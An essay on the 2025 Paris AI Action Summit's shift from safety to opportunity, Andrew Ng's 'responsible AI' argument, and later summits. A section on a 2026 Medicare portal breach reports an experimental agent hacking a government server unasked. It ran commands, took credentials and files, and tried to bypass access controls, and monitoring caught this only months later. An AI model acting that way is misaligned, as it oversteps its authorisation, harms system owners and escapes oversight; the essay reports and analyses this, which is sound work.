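# Andrew Ng and the Paris AI Action Summit's turn from safety to opportunity

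## What happened in Paris and what Ng wrote about it

President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The next was in New Delhi in February 2026. The Bletchley meeting dealt mainly with AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that no user intended. In Paris the hosts gave most of the programme to investment, adoption and access. Some people in the field welcomed the change, and others called the summit a missed opportunity.

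Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, was among those who welcomed it. He co-founded the deep-learning research team Google Brain and the online education company Coursera. He also founded DeepLearning.AI, which offers AI courses and publishes a weekly newsletter, The Batch, and he heads AI Fund, which invests in AI start-ups. He therefore has a commercial interest in how freely developers can build AI products, as do many others in this debate.

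### What governments had agreed before Paris

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part at Bletchley along with the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They saw two sources of danger, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". The second covers what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users, who cannot reliably stop or correct it. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to meet again. They did not promise binding rules, and the declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

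The Seoul texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full, are more specific. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without further safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. China joined the discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but is not listed as a signatory.

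Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made a parallel set of promises in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* records that each company would publish a safety framework before the French summit and explain when it would regard a risk as intolerable. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep the risk below its threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

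The organisers in Paris thus inherited several unfinished commitments. Governments still had to deliver proposals on thresholds, companies had to deliver frameworks, and an international panel of scientists had to deliver the final version of a safety report that governments had commissioned after Bletchley. The scientists delivered theirs on 29 January 2025. But the agenda had already begun to widen. In Seoul, ministers placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as related goals, and the summit's name no longer included the word "safety". The Seoul documents also refer to the coming meeting as the "AI Action Summit", so France had chosen that title by May 2024.

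### Why France called it an "Action" summit

Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, explained the shift from safety to opportunity in July 2024 on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so prevents people from "being on the front foot". She also thought that two earlier summits had produced enough voluntary commitments. The French would review those and continue the work on testing models, but they wanted "concrete actions". She believed a summit about frontier models or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) would mean little to most citizens, and she preferred to discuss what AI could do for cancer detection, education and the climate.

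Bouverot's main goal was what she called public interest AI, which meant helping countries without a strong technology sector obtain computing power, data and training. The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the wish to demystify the technology as "a shift from science fiction to reality". Before the meeting, Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* noted concern among AI safety researchers and advocates that France was moving to a growth agenda. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS took "action" in the summit's new name to mean the adoption of AI.

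### The Paris statement

The summit's main product was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which Macron's office released on 11 February. It is a non-binding text of six numbered paragraphs, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU member states had voted to endorse it on 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

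The signatories set out six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good outcomes for workers; environmental sustainability; and cooperation on governance. Nine countries founded a platform to support public interest AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, in partnership with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

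Safety comes up several times, but briefly. It appears twice as one adjective in a series, and once as a topic for "global reflection" alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. In the fifth paragraph, which is the most direct, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also undertake to keep addressing risks to information integrity, the only risk they single out in that paragraph.

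Unlike the Seoul documents, the text does not mention frontier models, catastrophic harm, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. It also omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose before Paris and the scientists' safety report. The signatories did reaffirm a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent international scientific panel, both under a United Nations agreement.

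Press counts of the signatories vary, partly because some outlets counted organisations along with countries. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58 countries, the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gave 60, and eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* gave 61. The list also changed. Macron's office said on 11 February that more countries could still join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The office's list that day had 58 numbered countries but included Estonia twice. The version from the Canadian Prime Minister's office (2025), which the newswire CNW (2025) carried on 12 February, has Cambodia in place of the second Estonia. The best figure with a date is therefore 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, as of 12 February 2025.

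China, France and India signed. Six of the 28 countries represented at Bletchley are not on the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### The British and American refusals

The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement. A spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. A minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, and added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to identify what in the text the government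 disagreed with. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it left open the chance to work closely with American partners.

The American reasons are less well documented. Neither government explained itself immediately, and The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* relayed only reports that the United States disliked wording such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". The fullest evidence of the American position is Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February. Vance complained of too much regulation, while the British complained of too little substance on security, so the two refusals should not count as a single objection.

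Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, began by setting his subject against that of the Bletchley summit: he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", he said, and not safety. He then made four points:

- The United States would keep its lead in AI and be the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship.
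- The administration would favour AI that made workers more productive and would not treat their replacement as inevitable.

Vance addressed safety directly in two passages of his speech. In the first, he said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety." In the second, he raised what economists call regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to serve their own interests. He argued that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company.

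Vance saw dangers in AI, but mostly in its use by hostile states. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and warned that partnership with authoritarian governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Near the end, he said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters", a qualification that many short accounts of the speech leave out. He did not say which concerns should remain or who should deal with them.

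### Investment, and a lighter touch on regulation

Macron announced that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France. The largest part, between €30 billion and €50 billion, was to come from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield pledged another €20 billion. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched a €200 billion initiative for AI in Europe, including €20 billion for four "gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models. These totals were pledges and targets, and much of the money was private, so they are a poor guide to what governments would spend.

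European leaders still wanted some rules. Macron called on the EU to simplify its regulation, but in his closing address he also asked for a "framework of trust" and said that AI needed rules to move forward, as Stieffatre reported in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Vance had left by then, according to DW. Shortly after the summit, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue companies for harm caused by AI.

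### The two texts in The Batch

The Batch published two pieces on the summit, a week apart, and only the first has Ng's name on it. The first is a letter signed "Andrew" that opens the issue of The Batch (2025) dated 12 February, the day after the summit closed. Its web version is titled *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*.

Ng spends most of the letter proposing to replace "AI safety" with "responsible AI", a term that places the duty to avoid harm on the people who build and use AI applications. Paris is the occasion for the argument but takes up little of the text. Ng quotes Vance's opening lines and is "thrilled to see the U.S. government focus on opportunities in AI". He is more guarded about the summit itself, saying he is "hopeful" that it will lead to acceleration, unlike Bletchley, which he blames for slowing European AI. He does not discuss the Paris statement,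 the refusals to sign it or the investment pledges, and he does not quote Vance's later qualification about safety. The emailed and web versions differ in a few small details (the web version adds power plants to a list of things that ought to be safe), but the passages on Vance and Paris are the same, and neither version contains the word "doomsayers".

The statement that "doomsayers have lost influence" comes from *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an unsigned news article in The Batch, the newsletter published by a company Ng founded. The Batch's listing (2025) dates the article 19 February 2025, and it ran in that day's issue, *Grok 3 Scales Up, Mobile Apps Generated To Order* (2025). The statement appears under the heading "Why it matters", where the article also describes a major shift in global AI policy, with officials turning to economic growth, security, misuse and bias.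 Ng may well agree with the statement, but it isn't in his signed letter in the same issue, which is about a drone that helped to rescue a police officer and was made by a company in AI Fund's portfolio.

The article is a useful summary of the week, with some loose wording. The writer credits France with the private investors' money and describes the earlier summits as emphasising "existential risks", a phrase that the Bletchley governments did not use. The writer also refers to "tight regulations proposed at past summits", although a later paragraph notes that those meetings avoided binding rules. The writer names none of the doomsayers said to have lost influence, and offers no measure of their influence before or after. The article's evidence is Europe's turn towards investment, the withdrawn directive, and American resistance to global regulation, which supports a claim about governments'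 priorities in February 2025. The newsletter's closing comment goes further and calls the risks that governments were turning away from "unrealistic".

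## Can AI itself be unsafe, or only its uses?

Ng's case for saying "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety" depends on his claim that AI does harm only through how people apply it. If he is right, companies and governments that try to make AI models safe are working on the wrong thing. Otherwise, they need to check how developers build the models as well as how people use them.

### The laptop and the aeroplane

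In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, Ng compares AI with a laptop and contrasts both with an aeroplane. His argument has five steps:

1. Some things are unsafe because of their construction. An unsafe aeroplane has "a large chance of mishap" even when an attentive and skilled pilot flies it.
2. Other things are safe or unsafe only in use. People can use a laptop well or irresponsibly, but the laptop itself is neither safe nor unsafe.
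3. AI is a general-purpose technology like the laptop, so the way someone chooses to use it determines whether it does harm.
4. People who want to prevent harm should therefore work on applications, not on the underlying technology.
5. "Responsible AI" is the better name for that work, because "AI safety" presupposes that the technology can be unsafe.

Ng does want to prevent harms such as nonconsensual sexually explicit deepfakes, misinformation, potentially unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive applications, and says "we definitely want to stamp these out". He would also discourage people from using good products in harmful ways.

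Most of the argument depends on the claim that AI resembles a laptop. Ng bases this claim on AI's many applications, but a thing can have many uses and still be badly built. Electricity has many uses too, and Ng includes power plants among the things engineers should make safe. Even a laptop can be built unsafely, with a battery that overheats.

Ng's objection to the word "safety" also applies to only one kind of safety work. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" safety for the traditional engineering practice of assessing a system in its context of use, such as the roads and weather in which a self-driving car will operate. "Upstream" safety is work on frontier models that goes beyond any particular application, for example on a model's ability to evade human control. Ng objects to the upstream kind. He recommends something close to downstream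 safety, so engineers already use the word for the work he favours.

### A more careful version of the argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a similar case a year earlier in the AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) shared in March 2024. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Unlike Ng, they explain at length why safety should depend on context.

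One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email may read like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the linked page or attachment, which the model never sees. A developer could therefore prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons, saying that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general. They add that propagandists don't need false statements, because a propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and then supply the misleading context.

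Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. For example, email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. The two also want red teams to find out what new abilities the best models give attackers, instead of asking whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes.

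This argument is stronger than Ng's but narrower. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are writing mainly about misuse. They think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. They also accept that it makes sense to study the models themselves when people rely too heavily on them for medical or legal advice. Unsafe medical diagnosis is on Ng's list of harms, so at least one of his harmful applications depends partly on how good the model is. Deepfake pornography is a mixed case, because a model cannot determine whether the person in an image has consented, but many developers prevent their models from generating any nudity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade-off.

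*AI safety is not a model property* drew a direct reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. Its writer agrees that some safety measures belong in the wider system or the deployment setting, but maintains that others belong in the model. On this view, developers have to decide case by case, and blanket statements that exclude either level are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor had left some room for this view. In AI Snake Oil they wrote that red teaming and alignment have some use but are too narrow, and that developers should block two kinds of output whatever the user intends: AI-generated child sexual abuse material and copyrighted work that a model has memorised. They also conceded that defences outside the model burden everyone else. For example, people can no longer assume that a realistic image or video is authentic, and have to learn other ways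 of judging it.

### The Medicare portal breach

Ng's aeroplane example provides a test of his claim about AI. If a system does harm even when a careful user gives it an ordinary task, the fault lies at least partly in how it was built. The June 2026 breach of an Australian government website comes close to such a case.

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and had not given the full set of safeguards in its public products. It gave the model research questions like those users might ask, and expected it to answer them from published statistics. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI's description of the task in question, which was to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria.

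The model was working as an agent, so it could browse websites and run commands as well as write text. It had difficulty finding the figure. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that draws on documents released in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It ran commands, read source code, retrieved internal files and wrote its own files to the server. OpenAI said the model was still looking for the original information when it did all this, and that there was no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

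Most of the public detail about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI, whose account changed on one point. On 10 September the company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that it had no evidence of access to credentials. In the later statement that Gibson quotes, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things.

Misuse does not explain what happened, because nobody asked the agent to break into anything and the question about skin medicines was harmless. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent "scaled the fence", according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

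The way OpenAI ran the model was clearly at fault. The company gave a model with reduced safeguards access to the live internet, and its security team documented the breach only in August, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who thought the delay was the main lesson. He said that if one of the best-resourced laboratories cannot see such activity as it happens, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. The portal also had a weakness, which Services Australia confirmed and began to repair.

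However, the missing safeguards explain only why nothing stopped the agent. The attempt to get in came from the model itself, and OpenAI's review found related activity elsewhere. Its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after a separate breach in July, at the technology firm Hugging Face, OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour involved.

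The fault therefore lay in both the model and its deployment, which refutes the general claim that a person's choice of use determines whether AI does harm. It does not show that the model was as bad as Ng's unsafe aeroplane, which has a large chance of mishap even with a skilled pilot. OpenAI was closer to a test pilot flying a prototype without some of its safety equipment, and it has not said how often its agents behave this way. A few breaches among billions of runs would be a very low rate, but even a very low rate can produce many incidents when companies run agents on that scale.

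### An ordinary engineering fault?

A defender of Ng could reply that this was an ordinary engineering fault in a product. A model does nothing by itself. OpenAI had connected this one to the internet and given it a task, which made it an application in Ng's sense, though an unfinished one. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". The remedies were also fairly ordinary. OpenAI restricted network access, expanded its monitoring and promised to watch new models more closely during training. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the incident unacceptable but said its direct implications were minor.

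Much of this is right, but it is a poor defence of the laptop comparison. Engineering faults make aeroplanes unsafe, and Ng agrees that people should strive to build safe aeroplanes. Anyone who calls the breach an engineering fault accepts that AI agents, at least, can be unsafe because of how they are built.

The timing is also awkward for Ng, because OpenAI was still training and testing the model. Advice to concentrate on the products that people build with AI would have come too late. And if training taught the model to look for ways around an obstacle, an engineer couldn't fix that by deleting a single line of code. OpenAI would have to change the training or contain the resulting model.

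During the Paris summit, the AI researcher Rob Miles responded to Vance's speech by objecting to a light touch on AI. In a post on X quoted in *AI Accelerationism Goes Global* (Wright and Echols, 2025), he said that the American government had at last found the right approach to an emerging technology, but had applied it to "basically the only technology where that's actually a terrible idea". Wright and Echols describe him as generally sharing Vance's dislike of regulation, so he and Ng may agree about most inventions and disagree only about whether AI is like them.

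In the quoted passage, Miles gave no reason for the exception, but the Medicare breach suggests one. A laptop that cannot open a web page displays an error message, whereas the agent looked for another way in. Governments can often leave a new product alone and correct mistakes as they appear, but this works less well when a system does things that nobody asked for and its developer takes almost two months to notice. The harm in Australia was small, though, so the breach only weakly supports a claim as broad as his.

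European lawmakers had already put both kinds of danger into Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory paragraph on systemic risks that does not impose duties by itself. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, writes that these risks include lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with cyber capabilities, disinformation and major accidents in critical sectors. They also include unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves. The wording about control echoes the Bletchley Declaration.

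Europe's lawmakers showed that they could address misuse and loss of control in one law without first deciding which matters more. But Constantin goes too far in writing that Europe thereby "settled the argument in law", because lawmakers can list a risk without good evidence that it is real.

### What the choice of term changes

Ng expects the new term to produce more thoughtful conversations about what to do. The term could also change whom people hold responsible for harm. In the Medicare case it makes little difference, because OpenAI developed the model, set the task and ran the agent. It matters more when one company trains a model and another builds a product with it. Suppose the product breaks into a server while a customer uses it for routine research. Someone who believes only applications can be unsafe will hold the product's maker or the customer responsible, although neither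 controlled the training.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that responsibility for misuse is "extremely messy". They think developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since developers profit from beneficial ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor know of no legal tool to enforce this. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

The Australian government found that responsibility for an agent's own actions was unclear as well. In late September it wanted to pursue criminal charges if possible but had not yet determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One was to consider reforming the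 criminal law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The reviewers suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The developer would have this duty no matter who was using the model.

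The other practical difference is whether to test a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. If AI is neither safe nor unsafe until then, there is little reason to do so. Australia nevertheless plans to have its AI Safety Institute carry out independent assessments of models, and a new regulator could penalise companies that do not allow them. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour outside testers, but for a different reason: a developer has little incentive to discover a form of misuse it cannot prevent.

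A supporter of "responsible AI" could accept all these measures as part of a developer's responsibility. The label therefore matters less than the belief that AI is like a laptop, which would make testing the model itself seem pointless. But tests before release would not have protected the Medicare portal, because the breach happened during OpenAI's own training and evaluation. To prevent another such breach, regulators would also have to check how companies contain their models while testing them.

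## Did Paris set back international coordination on AI risk?

Critics called Paris a setback for at least five reasons: weaker language about risk, no follow-up to the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, a marginal place for the scientists' safety report, no clear future forum for the worst risks, and an open split among major powers. The language is still weaker, and most of the follow-up is still missing. The safety report has regained its place, and the United Nations has since opened a new forum. The split no longer shows in the summits' declarations, but Washington and Beijing are now building rival groupings.

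### What the critics wanted

In Anthropic's statement on the summit, Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company, thanked the French government and then urged the next hosts not to "repeat this missed opportunity". He wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI. He also wanted governments to confront security risks, including weapons built with AI's help and AI systems that act on their own, and to prepare for a great disruption of work. Most specifically, he asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators measure dangerous capabilities. Only part of this concerns international coordination, since keeping democracies ahead is a competitive aim, which Vance shared.

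Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the safety report, wrote on X that the summit had missed an opportunity, and that science showed major risks on a timescale that "requires world leaders to take them much more seriously" (quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley (Financial Times, quoted in MacCarthy's *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, 2025). His institute had urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, which it considered extremely vague, according to CSIS.

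The forecaster Peter Wildeford gave the most detailed criticism, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. He objected that the signatories had dropped the warning about "unintended issues of control" that France accepted at Bletchley, that the organisers had relegated a 298-page scientific report to one of many side events, and that governments had asked companies for nothing new. In his view, summits exist so that governments can agree on where AI is going and tell companies what outcomes they want. Yet he welcomed the French investment and agreed with much of Vance's speech, so he was not objecting to the pursuit of growth.

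Some of this criticism reached the organisers before the summit opened. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the newsletter had leaked a draft of the statement the week before. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the draft's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", but the final text was identical to the draft.

*AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) collects conflicting views from participants at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Rob Reich, a senior fellow, deplored the "demotion of safety concerns to an afterthought" and thought national ambitions had crowded out global governance. Fei-Fei Li, the institute's co-director and a keynote speaker, found the summit "quite energizing" and wanted governments to follow "science, not science fiction". Riana Pfefferkorn,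 a policy fellow, was encouraged by the safety research she saw at side events, much of it on harms that AI already causes. Li and Pfefferkorn do not really answer Reich, because researchers can have a productive week even when governments agree on very little.

### Who welcomed the change

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, hoped Paris would "once and for all marginalize" existential risk. Like Ng, he considers such fears a distraction from dangers that researchers can already test for, such as help with biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. But he writes that developers must manage those dangers "at the model level", which Ng's preference for working on applications would rule out.

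MacCarthy and Wildeford also disagreed about the refusals to sign. MacCarthy regretted them because American and British signatures would have helped to confirm the new agenda, while Wildeford welcomed them because he thought the statement ignored the real dangers. The British government objected partly because the text contained too little on national security. Refusing to sign therefore did not imply support for Ng's view, and Britain's refusal suggests disagreement with it.

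The two camps also disagree about Britain's decision, days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Reich saw the change as part of the retreat from safety. MacCarthy replied, in effect, that the institute had always tested for practical dangers and now had a name that matched its work. He quotes the government's explanation, which lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. Work on these dangers is still safety work, but the examples all involve people misusing AI, and none involves losing control of it.

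Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who sat on the summit's steering committee, made a different case for a wider agenda. *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press, is her speech for a dinner at the Élysée Palace on 10 February, where Vance was among the guests. She argued that efficiency is not the purpose of AI, that its benefits are not inevitable, and that governments do not have to choose between safety and progress. Environmental standards led carmakers to develop catalytic converters, she said, and aviation rules made aircraft safer. Her examples show that regulation can encourage invention, but not that it usually does. The threats she named were discrimination, insecurity and damage to social cohesion. She spoke before the summit had ended, so she was mainly arguing for what it should do, not judging its results.

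The best argument for Paris is probably its breadth. More than twice as many countries signed the Paris statement as took part at Bletchley. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes the "limited participation" of the earlier summits and says France wanted an equivalent of the UN's climate conferences. The summit also covered more subjects. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say the environmental impact of AI had entered international politics and was "there to stay". They have been right so far, as governments again stressed energy-efficient AI in New Delhi a year later.

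But many people who wanted a broader agenda were disappointed too. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who attended as delegates, feared that a race between countries would take priority over the public interest the summit was meant to serve. *The Paris AI Summit*, by the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, welcomed the move away from existential threats but still called the meeting a missed opportunity for global governance. MacCarthy also used the phrase "missed opportunity", but meant the American and British refusals.

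### Did Bletchley slow European AI?

Ng sees the 2023 Bletchley summit as the mistake. In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* he writes that it slowed European AI development "without making anyone safer", because it wasted time on "science-fiction AI fears". He gives no evidence that the summit slowed development or that it failed to make anyone safer.

The first half is doubtful. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, so no European company had to delay a model because of it. Ng's next sentence is about business leaders at Davos who worried about Europe's "regulatory morass", but the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, two years before Bletchley. American and Chinese officials also took part in the Bletchley summit, so if time spent on far-fetched fears slows a country's AI industry, Ng needs to explain why it slowed Europe's in particular.

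Ng could be partly right if Bletchley persuaded European negotiators to add duties for developers of general-purpose models to the AI Act, or to make existing ones stricter, because that may have raised costs. They reached their political agreement on the Act in December 2023, the month after the summit. Recital 110 echoes Bletchley, but that alone does not show that the summit changed developers' duties. Better evidence would be drafts from before and after the summit that differ in the relevant articles, or accounts from negotiators who changed their minds there. Examples of models that European developers postponed or investors they lost because of Bletchley would also support him. A fall in European investment or model releases after November 2023, compared with similar countries outside the EU, would be weaker evidence.

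The second half of Ng's claim is harder to dismiss. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and in late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, as MacCarthy recounts. Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the safety report. These are real results, but what they produced was knowledge about risk, and MacCarthy does not identify any harm that the tests prevented. Ng could more easily have defended the claim that Bletchley's effect on safety was unproven.

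### More signatures, weaker words

Most of the governments that had stayed out of the Paris declaration endorsed the one from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Other counts range from 88 to 91 countries and organisations. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration. Of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list, only Türkiye is also missing from this one.

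The declaration won wide agreement because it committed governments to very little. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times. In the passage closest to the subject, the endorsers recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures", and call it important to understand "potential security aspects" better. In Paris, governments had at least commended the work of Bletchley and Seoul. Britain's position is especially hard to explain, since it rejected the Paris statement for having too little on national security and then endorsed this declaration, which has nothing on it.

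According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), leading AI companies made voluntary commitments in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. The broader testing could reveal faults that tests in English miss, but neither commitment deals with dangerous capabilities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed loss of control and national security "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", without any effect on the official outcome. Russell, more positive than he had been about Paris, called it a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

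Some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit was a natural continuation of Paris. The explicit warnings made at Bletchley were absent from both summits, which had different hosts, and the governments that objected in Paris did not get the warnings restored in New Delhi.

### Thresholds and red lines

The companies' part of the Seoul agreement survived Paris fairly well. Wildeford credits Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI with new safety frameworks shortly before the summit. The French company Mistral had promised one but not produced it, which he took as proof that voluntary promises work only if somebody complains when a company breaks them. By November 2025, the number of companies with such frameworks had more than doubled within the year, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, though the frameworks' effectiveness in practice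 remained uncertain.

Governments did much less. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration included the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

In September 2025 campaigners tried to restart this work from outside the summits. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures signed it at first, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to create a body to enforce the bans. The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested several, including bans on AI systems copying themselves without permission and on AI control of nuclear weapons.

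A red line is simpler than a threshold, because governments can prohibit an outcome without first agreeing on how to measure a model's abilities. But a red line still needs enforcement, which the United States opposed. Days after the announcement, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He took the same position in New Delhi.

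In July 2026 the Brookings Institution and a European partner held a private discussion on the year's summits. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the participants doubted the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems. The campaigners therefore had little chance of meeting their deadline.

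Some of the work has moved to national governments. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also lets developers voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. The purpose of the Seoul plan was to set shared thresholds, but the US process is classified, so other countries cannot easily adopt or check it.

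### The safety report after Paris

Despite its poor treatment in Paris, the scientists' report continued with broad international support. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Between editions, the scientists also published two updates because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report.

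The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face an "evidence dilemma". They may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. This position is more cautious than the one either side of the Paris argument usually attributed to the other. The report also separates risks that have already caused documented harm from those that remain uncertain.

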